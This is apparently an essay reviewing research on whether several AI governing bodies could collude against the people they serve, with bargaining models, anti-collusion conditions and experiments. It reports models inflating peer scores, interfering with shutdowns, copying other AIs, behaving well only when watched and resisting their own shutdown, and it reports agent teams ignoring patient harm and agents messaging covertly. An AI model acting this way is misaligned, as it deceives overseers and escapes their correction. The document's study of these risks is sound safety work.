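Suppose the new AI has to decide how to use a power station. It gives A's and B's goals equal weight, so each project's score is the average of its worth to A and its worth to B. A project worth 10 to one of them and nothing to the other scores 5. A shared project worth 7 to each scores 7, so the new AI chooses that. Heating homes might be worth 30 to people, but it scores 0 because it is worth nothing to A or B. If people were a third party with equal weight, heating homes would score 10 and the shared project less than 5, so the new AI would heat homes instead. A and B would both lose the shared project, which gives them a reason not to include people.

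A merger would also undermine Hanson's hope that AIs will keep a shared law for their own protection, because once they had become a single AI, they would no longer have to fear being robbed by each other.

### Rivals who talk to each other more often

Ruthenis finds these methods plausible but thinks AIs could leave people out without using any of them. He asks readers to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe whose land has attracted two industrial nations, old enemies that hate each other much more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe knows where the resources are. She offers to guide one nation to them and help it trap the other, in return for protection and a share of the wealth.

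It is a sensible offer, and the nation considers it honestly. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand in seconds what takes her ten minutes to explain. Before its next meeting with her, the nation hints to its rival about her offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. The rival grows suspicious, so the trap becomes less useful. After a few more rounds, both nations know her plan. The rival makes a better offer than hers, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

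Ruthenis argues that each round of negotiation gives the parties who are present another chance to protect their own interests. Over many rounds, the terms shift in their favour and against anyone who is rarely there. This doesn't require the strong parties to like or trust each other much. He thinks the same thing happens when oligarchs exploit a country's population together even though they fear one another.

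In the earlier example, people could offer A part of their 20 units in return for protection. But B could offer A part of the same 20 units in return for help in taking them, and B would gain as long as it kept any of them. To outbid B, people would have to give A almost everything they own, so the rivalry between A and B would mostly benefit A.

Ruthenis invented the story, so it shows how exclusion could happen but not how often it would. But his version assumes much less than Yudkowsky's, because the AIs don't have to prove anything or be superintelligent. In the four-body country, the bodies could exchange thousands of messages about the power shortage before the tenant gets her first hearing. People could try to keep up by having AI agents negotiate for them, but they would then depend on those agents staying on their side.

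### Whether AIs could trust one another's promises

The premise that AIs can make credible agreements looks weakest for AIs like today's. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022), who co-wrote an early proposal for having AIs debate each other, doubts that reading code will matter much when AIs first begin to cooperate. He expects those AIs to be so messy that they will have to study each other's behaviour with the same kinds of tools people use. A language model is mostly a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, and no line of its code specifies its goals. Two such models therefore have no written goals to average, and either could show the other a program it isn't running.

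Today's models can read ordinary programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even without comments or informative class names. Newer models would probably do better. In a separate experiment, AI agents wrote strategies for each other to read, and those told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents.

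These strategies were short scripts, much easier to understand than the models that read them. But an AI could hand a decision over to a script and let others read the script. The smart contracts that Ruan and Zhang propose for keeping agents accountable could serve as such scripts. A and B could also use them to bind themselves to an agreement against people, unless the contracts that humans write rule it out.

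Duclaux and colleagues proved that letting programs inspect each other adds nothing if each program can change its behaviour without changing what its opponent sees. They give the example of an AI that behaves well on test questions and differently everywhere else. This already concerns people who test AIs, since some models can detect when they are being tested. A would have the same problem, because B might keep its promises only while A is testing it.

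A jointly built successor has a similar weakness. If A and B train it, they need to know that it will pursue the goals they agreed on, and people don't yet know how to ensure this for the AIs they train. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to solve this problem, and they may, but we can't conclude much from that about the AIs that come before them.

AIs may not need neat goals or readable code to make binding commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists other means they might develop, such as retraining themselves, using tools that reveal a model's inner workings, or delegating to a successor trained to make decisions in a particular way. But commitments can also prevent an agreement. DiGiovanni describes one AI locking in a demand for 50% of a resource while another locks in a demand for 70%. Similarly, if A insists on 12 of the 20 human units and B insists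 on 14, they can't both get what they want. They may end up fighting, which could save people's share or harm people badly.

AI systems don't always need proof that others will cooperate before they cooperate themselves. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others. In the version of the example without a fine, A only needed to think there was more than a one in four chance that B would join. Binding promises matter most where the rules reward an AI for reporting its partner, so the difficulty of making such promises is a good reason to have those rules. But that difficulty doesn't protect people from joint disregard, which requires no promises.

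### Whether every AI would gain

The first premise depends on the AIs being similar in strength and equally indifferent to people. Suppose one AI, A, controls 70 units and another, B, controls only 10. B might gain a few units by helping A take the human share, but it would then be alone against A. B might therefore prefer to keep people as possible allies, depending on how coalitions form.

The AIs may also be aligned to differing degrees. Suppose B values each unit that people hold at 80% of a unit of its own. In the version without a fine, defending people is then better for B whatever A does. Even if A attacks, B gets the equivalent of 51 units by defending people and 50 by joining in. Once A expects this, it should defend people too, although it doesn't care about them. But B has to value people's units at more than 75% of its own before it will defend them against A, which is a high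 threshold. In a group of 20, a single AI like B might also be unable to stop the other 19.

Christiano objects more generally that the argument focuses too much on AIs' incentives. He says realistic proposals can rely on gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model to score better. People could use it to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Such an AI might keep objecting even when it would gain by staying silent. Yudkowsky therefore has to show both that AIs would cooperate and that this kind of training would fail to produce working checks. Christiano acknowledges that he may have misunderstood point 35, which could be a reply to weaker proposals.

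Like Karnofsky's scheme, this depends on people running the training and being able to understand the objections. If the four bodies controlled their own training, they could train an auditor that raised objections to raise fewer.

### Whether people could join the agreement

The premise that people can't verify or join these agreements is stronger, although verification may be less hopeless than Yudkowsky suggests. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of a formal proof library of about 159,000 lines. Nobody has to trust those agents, because a proof checker called Lean confirms every theorem. People could also use a checker to confirm a proof about an AI's commitment without following the proof. They would still need to know that the theorem means what they think it means, and that the AI is running the code the theorem describes.

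Even then, people could check the AIs' promises, but the AIs would also need some way to check people's promises. A person has no source code to show and may change her mind. She could promise through a contract or a law, but the AIs would need to trust whoever enforces it. She also can't merge with the AIs into a joint successor. The successor could still give weight to her interests, but only if the AIs that build it agree.

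The last premise is that the AIs would refuse to include people, because including them leaves less for everyone else. This follows if the total is fixed, people add nothing to it, and the AIs don't care about them. In the example, letting people keep 10 of their 20 units would leave A and B with 45 each instead of 50. But suppose that people, if excluded, could reduce the two AIs' combined share by 12 units, perhaps by refusing to maintain the power grid. A and B would then get only 44 each by leaving people out, so they would do better to let people keep the 10 units.

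## The case that checks hold only if people keep leverage or the AIs are aligned

In the last example, people kept half of their 20 units because they had leverage over the two AIs, which would lose 12 units if people refused to maintain the power grid. Mohseni models what happens as AIs become more capable and people lose their leverage. He concludes that people then stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AIs care about them. If he is right, checks among the four bodies protect residents only when the checks give residents leverage or keep the bodies aligned with the residents.

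### Mohseni's bargaining model

Residents who once had a living standard of 100 might accept 55 if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with 40. Mohseni calls 100 their pre-AI baseline and 40 their disagreement point. The disagreement point can be far below the baseline even without a war, because an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials.

In the model, people and a single AI divide one unit of resources. If people receive a share x, their living standard is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much they can do with resources. Their living standard rises with their share, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the baseline living standard is about 0.63. AI then improves people's technology, which raises s. If s reaches 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before, so x_h,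 the share that restores the baseline, is 0.1.

The AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces from each unit of resources when people support it. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of this that it could still produce without them, from θ = 0, where it can produce nothing alone, to θ = 1, where it doesn't need people. To keep their support, the AI must give people enough resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose this takes 5% of the resources.

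### What people can get from an AI that doesn't care about them

Suppose an AI cares only about its own output and has a capability of 100 and an independence (θ) of 0.6. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces 60. If it gives people 20% and they support it, it produces 80 from the rest, so it gains from the deal. If it gives them 40%, it produces 60, the same as working alone. It will therefore give at most 40%, or 1 − θ.

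People end up better off than before AI only if they get more than a share x_h of the resources. Exchange can benefit both sides only if x_h is smaller than 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence, so with x_h = 0.1, θ must stay below 0.9. (If sustaining human labour took more than a tenth of the resources, that larger share would set the limit instead.) At θ = 0.95, the AI would give people at most 5% of the resources. With that 5%, their living standard would be 0.39, about 62% of the baseline.

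Capability makes no difference to this limit. An AI with a capability of 1,000 and the same independence of 0.6 produces 600 alone, so it too gains nothing from trading with people once it gives them 40%. An AI could therefore be a good or bad trading partner at any level of capability, depending on how much it still needs people. Mohseni assumes that independence will grow with capability, because AIs will learn to do all human work and robots will take over the supply chain for computing. He accepts that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

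The Foresight Institute relies on comparative advantage, but that doesn't remove the limit. Comparative advantage implies that people add something to what the AI can produce, so θ stays below 1, but people in this example need θ to stay below 0.9.

Rivalry among AIs does help people. If two AIs compete for people's support and people can work with only one, each will raise its offer until it would gain nothing by winning. People then receive the full value of their support, which is the best result that Brin or the Foresight Institute could hope for from competition. But at an independence of 0.95, that value is only 5% of the resources. The AIs may not compete at all if they are copies of one model or have the same developer.

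People might instead threaten to damage the AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni writes the damage as γ, a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and people's full support. With a threat, the most the AI will give people rises to 1 − θ + γ. Once the AI no longer needs people, that maximum is just γ, so people must be able to destroy more than 10% of its potential output to stay above the baseline.

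Suppose residents can always destroy 20 units of an AI's output by cutting power to the data centres. When the AI's capability is 100, they can threaten 20% of its output, which is enough to protect their living standard. When its capability is 1,000, they can threaten only 2%, which would secure them less than a third of that standard. Their leverage shrinks even if nobody disarms them. The AI would also do better without the residents, which gives it a reason to remove the threat.

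### When the AI can dictate terms

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose an AI can produce nothing without people but negotiates much better than they do because it is faster, more patient or better at committing to a position. At the extreme, it can offer them the smallest share that they will accept and that will keep them working. A 5% share keeps them working and gives them a living standard of 0.39. They accept it if a breakdown would cost them 60% of the baseline, which would leave them with 0.25. They then live well below the baseline even though the AI depends on them completely.

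Mohseni computed outcomes for 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an AI that didn't care about people produced such a deal in only 37%. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. He also traced one possible path from a dependent AI to an independent one, on which people needed a third of the resources to match the baseline. People fell below the baseline when the AI's independence reached about 0.34, although trade could have kept them above it until 0.67. The losses could therefore start while AIs still depend heavily on people.

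In the four-body country, the engineers who maintain the grid have leverage, but they could still get a poor deal from an executive body that negotiates far better than they do. The tenant could fare worse than the engineers, because only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have leverage.

### How much an AI that needs nobody must care

When the AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, it will give them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment as a number α between 0 and 1, where the AI gives weight α to people's living standard and 1 − α to its own output.

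Restoring the baseline costs the AI a tenth of its output, or κ × 0.1, and gives people a living standard of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × κ × 0.1. Rearranging gives the minimum alignment:

α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

Giving people more wouldn't lower this minimum, because each addition helps them less than the one before. The minimum therefore applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI can dictate terms, it needs to care somewhat more, because it will stop giving once it would rather keep the next small amount than transfer it to people, and that may happen before they reach the baseline.

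| Capability (κ) | Output the AI gives up to restore the baseline | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

A value like 0.94 means little by itself, since it depends on the units in which we compare AI output with human welfare. The trend matters more: the required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows, because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants for every resource it leaves to people, while people's benefit from that resource stays the same.

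Imperfect training could raise the required alignment further. An AI might learn to care about something developers can measure, such as satisfaction scores, rather than people's welfare. If only half of its apparent concern for people depends on their actual welfare, an AI with an alignment of 0.94 bargains like one with 0.89.

Another problem with having several AIs is that each one that cares about people would prefer that the others support them. The AIs that care most spend first, which leaves them less to invest. In Mohseni's model, if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, a single AI that falls short of the figure in the last column eventually pulls people down to the baseline or below. One body that cares about people, out of four, would then not be enough. A constitution could prevent this by fixing each body's budget so that a selfish body can't grow faster than the others,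 but something would have to enforce those budgets.

### Who would enforce the law

People with no power of their own often keep their property because courts and police protect it. One objection to the model is that institutions could protect people from AIs in the same way. Mohseni agrees that they can while people still have leverage. An AI will respect contracts as long as it gains more from further trade than from breaking them, or institutions can impose penalties large enough to deter it.

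Once people have lost their leverage, a law can protect them only if something else enforces it. Mohseni says the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint built into the governing AI, which is a form of alignment. Even with institutions in place, people's protection would therefore still depend on whether the enforcer is aligned.

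Suppose the court does strike down the electricity rule, but the executive body controls the switches and leaves them as they are. The drafting and audit bodies could act against it, but like the court, they would lose their own electricity if they succeeded. They might act anyway because they are aligned and care about the tenant, or because residents have enough leverage to make them fear being replaced. Enforcement of the court's ruling therefore depends on alignment or leverage.

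Hanson and Assadi suggest another possible reason, which Mohseni's two kinds of enforcer don't clearly cover. They expect AIs to protect people's property because the AIs fear for their own. In the model, other AIs would impose a cost on the executive body for ignoring the court. If the other three bodies would reliably take more than 10% of its potential output whenever it did so, it would heat the homes even if it didn't care about anyone in them. This cost might also last longer than a human threat, because the other bodies would become more capable along with the executive.

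So rivalry could in principle replace human leverage, but only if the rivals want to punish harm to people. Mohseni's bargaining model doesn't address whether they would, because it treats the AIs as one party. That depends on whether AIs would see mistreating people as a dangerous precedent or treat people as a separate case and protect only themselves, which is the dispute described earlier. Mohseni's separate result on monitors is that alignment lasts only while misaligned AIs are reliably caught and punished, which raises a similar doubt about who would punish them.

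### States that needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served people partly because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police and army, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. The paper suggests that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments responsive.

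AI could weaken people's leverage over governments. If AI companies produced most of the tax revenue, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' health and education. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers who might refuse orders. AI could also write and interpret laws that people can't follow without more AI. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt all this, such as saving money, keeping up with rival states and having officials who don't build up their own power.

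Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that can happen without a coup or a plan among the AIs. In their milder version, people stay rich and may still vote, but have less and less effect on what governments do. In the more extreme version, people struggle to meet basic needs. This resembles joint disregard across a whole society. A court or auditor looking for abuses of power might find none, because each agency that replaced its staff was allowed to do so.

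The best evidence that a state's dependence on its people matters comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and rely less on taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less accountable, and they can use the income to keep elites and the military loyal. One exception is Norway, which became rich from oil and remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions built earlier can survive when a state comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no state has ever been able to do without people entirely. We therefore can't learn from history how institutions would behave in a state that could.

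The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while AIs still needed a lot of human work, people might keep their leverage for a long time. The economy as a whole is probably still far from running without human labour. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

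### Legal rights for AIs as a basis for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is more hopeful and proposes giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The aim is to make future trade between people and AIs so valuable that neither side wants to fight. Assadi's case for AI property relies instead mainly on the fear of a bad precedent.

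They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer has a reason to delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. In their example, people and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

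A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking. Peace is then better for each side than war, as long as each expects the other to keep the peace.

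This depends on how patient the AI is. If it values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, its future trades are worth only 3,000 to it in total, so attacking is still better. Salib and Goldstein leave out such discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough, though an AI that makes thousands of trades a day might discount each by far less than 0.1%.

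They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the idea that people avoid fighting those they profit from, but they provide less evidence about what happens when one side has almost nothing to sell.

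Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even after AIs are better at everything, but this depends on what the AIs are short of. An AI with plenty of energy but too few computer chips might pay people in energy to maintain its servers, so that it can use its chips for something else. They accept that an AI short of energy would do best to take the power supply and let people starve, because people need energy to live. The winter power shortage in the four-body country is a case of this kind, though Salib and Goldstein add that a capable enough AI might end such a shortage by building fusion reactors.

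They disagree with Mohseni mostly about how long trade can protect people. Like him, they think legal rights fail once an AI has nothing to gain or fear from people, but they expect that point to come late. Mohseni's test is also harder to meet, because it requires that people stay above the baseline, not just that peace holds.

In their own illustration, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to end up with 40% of the resources if they fought, so they can bargain over the 20% that peace would save. If the AIs instead had a 90% chance of winning, people would expect only 8% from fighting and the AIs 72%, so a peaceful deal could leave people with anything from 8% to 28%. In the example where people need 10% to live as well as before, any deal that gave them less than that would leave them worse off than if AI had never existed.

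Legal rights can be valuable even without political power. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without a vote often have secure contracts and property, because a government that ruined them with taxes would lose the benefits of dealing with them. People in the four-body country would be in a similar position. The same incentive might protect an engineer whose work the grid depends on, but the tenant may have nothing the bodies want to buy.

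### Whether AIs would bother to harm people who don't matter

Losing leverage could also make people safer in one respect. Barnett (2024), who also supports legal rights for AIs, argues in a discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people become less important, harming them becomes easier for AIs but less useful. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, whom hardly anyone finds an obstacle because they don't run the world's major governments. If they did, others might have reason to oppose them.

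Mohseni accepts that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and can keep their baseline. Lost leverage therefore need not lead to disaster. But people may still occupy land or use energy that AIs want. Hunter-gatherers are a worrying comparison, since farmers and settlers took most of their land, often without seeing them as a serious threat. Barnett raises the comparison with wild animals, which people often kill by clearing forests rather than out of hostility, but he doubts that AIs would treat people this way. In the power shortage, though, the four bodies want the electricity even though they have no quarrel with the tenant.

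A critic in the same discussion argues that AIs could extort people instead of attacking them. People would rather meet the demands than fight, and the AIs could demand more as they grew stronger. Barnett replies that people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth, and he expects people to have something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this.

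Mohseni's model puts this claim in doubt. Suppose AI raises total income from 100 to 1,000 but people would get only 40 if bargaining failed. The extra wealth makes it easy for the AIs to leave people with more than 100, but a selfish AI with enough bargaining power has no reason to.

The critic also objects that human laws work largely because nearly everyone, including most police and judges, wants to follow accepted norms. If AIs lack this motive, the rules must also constrain the AIs that enforce them. Another participant answers that institutions already restrain fairly ruthless corporations and states. That is some reason for optimism, but corporations and states still rely on human staff, who can refuse to take part.

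### AIs whose goals have limits

The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends on AIs having insatiable goals. Mohseni assumes that the more capable an AI becomes, the more an extra resource is worth to it relative to what it is worth to people. This is plausible for an open-ended goal, such as making as many discoveries as possible, but less so for a court whose goal is to decide every case fairly, because once it has enough computing power, more would hardly help.

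If the AI's gains don't grow with its capability, it needs much less alignment. It would still need to care about people, but its alignment wouldn't have to be close to perfect. In the example where people need a tenth of the resources, the minimum alignment stays at about 0.14, or 0.21 if the AI dictates terms. Among Mohseni's computed cases in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could leave people much worse off, the median requirement fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

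The requirement would also stop rising if people became more productive with resources as fast as the AI did. If s always equalled κ, an alignment of 0.73 would be enough even for an extremely capable AI that dictated terms. But Mohseni doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy people need, and an AI with an open-ended goal could always use what was left.

So giving each of the four bodies a limited goal might protect residents better than adding a fifth body to watch them. But developers can't yet be sure an AI has the goal they intended.

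Limited goals also do less to preserve people's say than to preserve their income. An AI executive body with modest goals might keep every home warm and still refuse to let residents replace it. People may want to be able to correct an AI, and even an easily satisfied one has a reason to resist if correction would stop it from achieving its goal. Mohseni works out how aligned an AI that dictates terms must be to let people keep control. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI already has everything it wants. It then needs an alignment of at least 0.17 if full control would give people a 10% chance of correcting it, and at least 0.67 if they would certainly correct it. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

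## Whether AI overseers would report one another

Suppose the executive body in the four-body country heats fewer homes than it claims and keeps the electricity it saves. The audit body holds the meter readings and could expose the deception. The first disagreement is over whether it would. Karnofsky and Christiano hope that training can produce AI critics that report problems, while Yudkowsky expects a capable critic to make a deal with the AI it checks. Recent experiments suggest that a critic may also stay silent without a deal, because it favours an AI it has worked with or treats the problem as someone else's job.

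### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Eric Drexler, whose approach McCluskey preferred, makes the most detailed case that people can prevent collusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considers AI systems that answer questions at a superhuman level and assumes that any of them might deceive. He asks which arrangements would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish system, rather than trying to make each system trustworthy. He later republished the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

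He lists six conditions that help AIs collude and six that hinder them. The last column below applies them to the four-body country.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The four-body country |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Only four |
| A plan that survives a defector | A plan that fails if anyone defects | The audit body can expose the others, but they can ignore it |
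| Similar AIs with shared histories | Diverse AIs, some with opposed objectives | Four developers, but years of shared work |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Constant exchange of rules, accounts and rulings |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Repeated and mostly public decisions |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Every body knows the constitution and the other three |

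If any one critic can expose a deception, it goes unreported only if they all stay quiet. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of staying quiet, and they decide independently. A single critic lets the deception through 90% of the time, ten critics 35% of the time, and thirty only 4%. Giving the critics opposed objectives should also make each one less likely to stay quiet, which is why Karnofsky would reward some AIs only for finding flaws.

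Memory matters because collusion often involves returning an earlier favour. Drexler would apply a fixed model to each problem afresh, so neither a critic that let a flaw pass nor the AI it helped would have a record of the favour. He would also give each system only the information its task requires and let it communicate only through a few carefully chosen channels. A critic might then not know which AI wrote a plan or whether other critics are reading it. He expects developers to want most of this anyway, since competing proposals give better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models give stable results.

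Some of these conditions conflict with how government works. A court has to remember its precedents, and an auditor learns what to look for by following the same agency for years. Publishing every decision lets residents see what the bodies do, but it also lets each body check that the others have kept to an agreement.

Drexler's own design for large projects leaves the main decisions to humans. AIs compete to propose and criticise plans, and humans choose among them. Specialised AIs then carry out the work in small steps while others monitor it and report to humans. In the four-body country, nobody has the humans' role of choosing among plans and receiving reports.

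### Yudkowsky's reply and the cost to developers

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler online that if 20 AIs much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to find a set-up that stops them. Each AI could model the range of AIs it might be dealing with, and cooperate whenever enough of them seemed likely to do the same. If so, keeping the AIs ignorant of one another would hinder them less than Drexler hopes.

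Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can give two AIs exactly opposite goals, because this would require much finer control over an AI's goals than current training gives them. If two AIs did have such goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. AIs whose goals merely differ can still strike a deal. For example, both might prefer a coin toss for control of everything to leaving people able to switch them both off.

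Drexler answered that this doesn't address his proposal. His systems would perform bounded tasks and need not be minds with plans for the world, and he thinks that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked what those AIs could achieve before someone built stronger ones. Drexler would use them to plan, build and test defences, so that stronger AIs could do little harm. Yudkowsky would rather have one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, because AIs that watch one another for deception have to think about deception.

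The two partly disagree about what people will build. Drexler's argument seems strong for a large set of systems that each answer one question and keep no memory of it. Yudkowsky's seems stronger for a few long-running agents that have information about one another, and AI bodies that govern a country would probably be like this. Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody planned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that agents collaborated on a secret message board in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that investigators estimated roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

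McCluskey (2022), in *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, thinks Drexler's claim that people can readily avoid collusion is true in a narrow sense, but could lead them to underestimate the danger. He doubts ordinary developers because of what happens in computer security, where good protection is worthwhile but takes extra thought, so people neglect it unless someone presses them. The incentive could be worse in the four-body country. A long memory would make a developer's system more useful to buyers, and if the executive body does the buying, the residents who bear the added risk aren't the customers.

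### Models that protected the models they were grading

Researchers have begun to test whether current models will report on other models honestly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models tasks in which following instructions would lead to the loss of another AI. In one task, the model scored 20 of another AI's answers against a benchmark, and a low enough score would put that AI out of service. The researchers had prepared answers that deserved a failing score. In another task, the model cleared files from a server that was about to shut down, and its instructions implied leaving the other AI's files behind.

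The models knew the other AI only through records of past work together. The records described it as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other AI.

All eight models protected another AI in some way. They inflated scores, interfered with shutdowns, saved copies of the other AI, or followed the rules only when they believed people were watching. The rates varied widely, up to 99%. The models protected cooperative partners more, but they also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI was present.

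*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found the same pattern in most scenarios. Rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different results from before, possibly because the provider had changed something. If so, a government would have to retest an AI auditor after each update.

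The replication also replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. According to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), Potter and colleagues suggested that models may protect other AIs because they copy human concern for others from their training data, have a general aversion to harming other agents, or feel something like solidarity with AIs. The human comparison fits the first two explanations better than the third.

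Neither experiment can establish what motivated the models. In the replication, an AI classifier read the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in runs where it broke its instructions, and judged that in 99% of them the model had noticed the conflict and given a justification. But a model's written reasoning may not have caused its behaviour. The model may also have followed the story that the scenario suggested, or suspected that it was being tested. And because another party always faced shutdown or dismissal, the results don't show whether the same models would report a colleague that faced only a correction or a smaller budget.

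It is also unclear whether better models or better training will solve the problem. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models protected others less, though the decline wasn't steady. Longer reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT 5.2. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the rates for four kinds of protection added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points at three successive stages of training. Between the first and last stages, attempts to save the other AI fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but good behaviour only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so an inspector who measured only the attempts would have concluded that training had mostly worked.

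Some Claude models openly refused tasks that would shut down another AI. A refusal can also obstruct oversight, but unlike an inflated score, it alerts the person in charge.

The effect of shared history is the most worrying result for residents. The audit and executive bodies would deal with each other every day and could build up the kind of history that made AIs more protective of each other in the experiments. The tenant has no such history with either body. Drexler's limits on memory might therefore help even if no AI intends to collude.

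### Teams in which nobody took responsibility

An overseer can also fail because it regards a problem as outside its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. In the main test, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

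No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them at $4,000 each, and sending the other 73 patients home at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between overspending and missing cases, and the task description stated that a missed case was fatal.

A single agent did all the work in one condition, while a manager agent divided it among eight coders in the other. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models, running most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so the team missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet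 4.6.

The task in a second test was to build a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's good behaviour when working alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

To find out why teams did worse on the sepsis task, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than a single agent. Some agents that noticed harm ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. When bystanders each leave an emergency to the others, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility.

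Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for the three behaviours statistically reduced the gap to about 4 points, so the behaviours explain 84% of it. This is a correlation, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

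The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap.

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | No reliable improvement |
| Reviewers look specifically for dangers to the whole system | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
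| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement on two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | Effective on three models, uneven on two |
| Safety lead and safety specification together | Restored single-agent performance across models |

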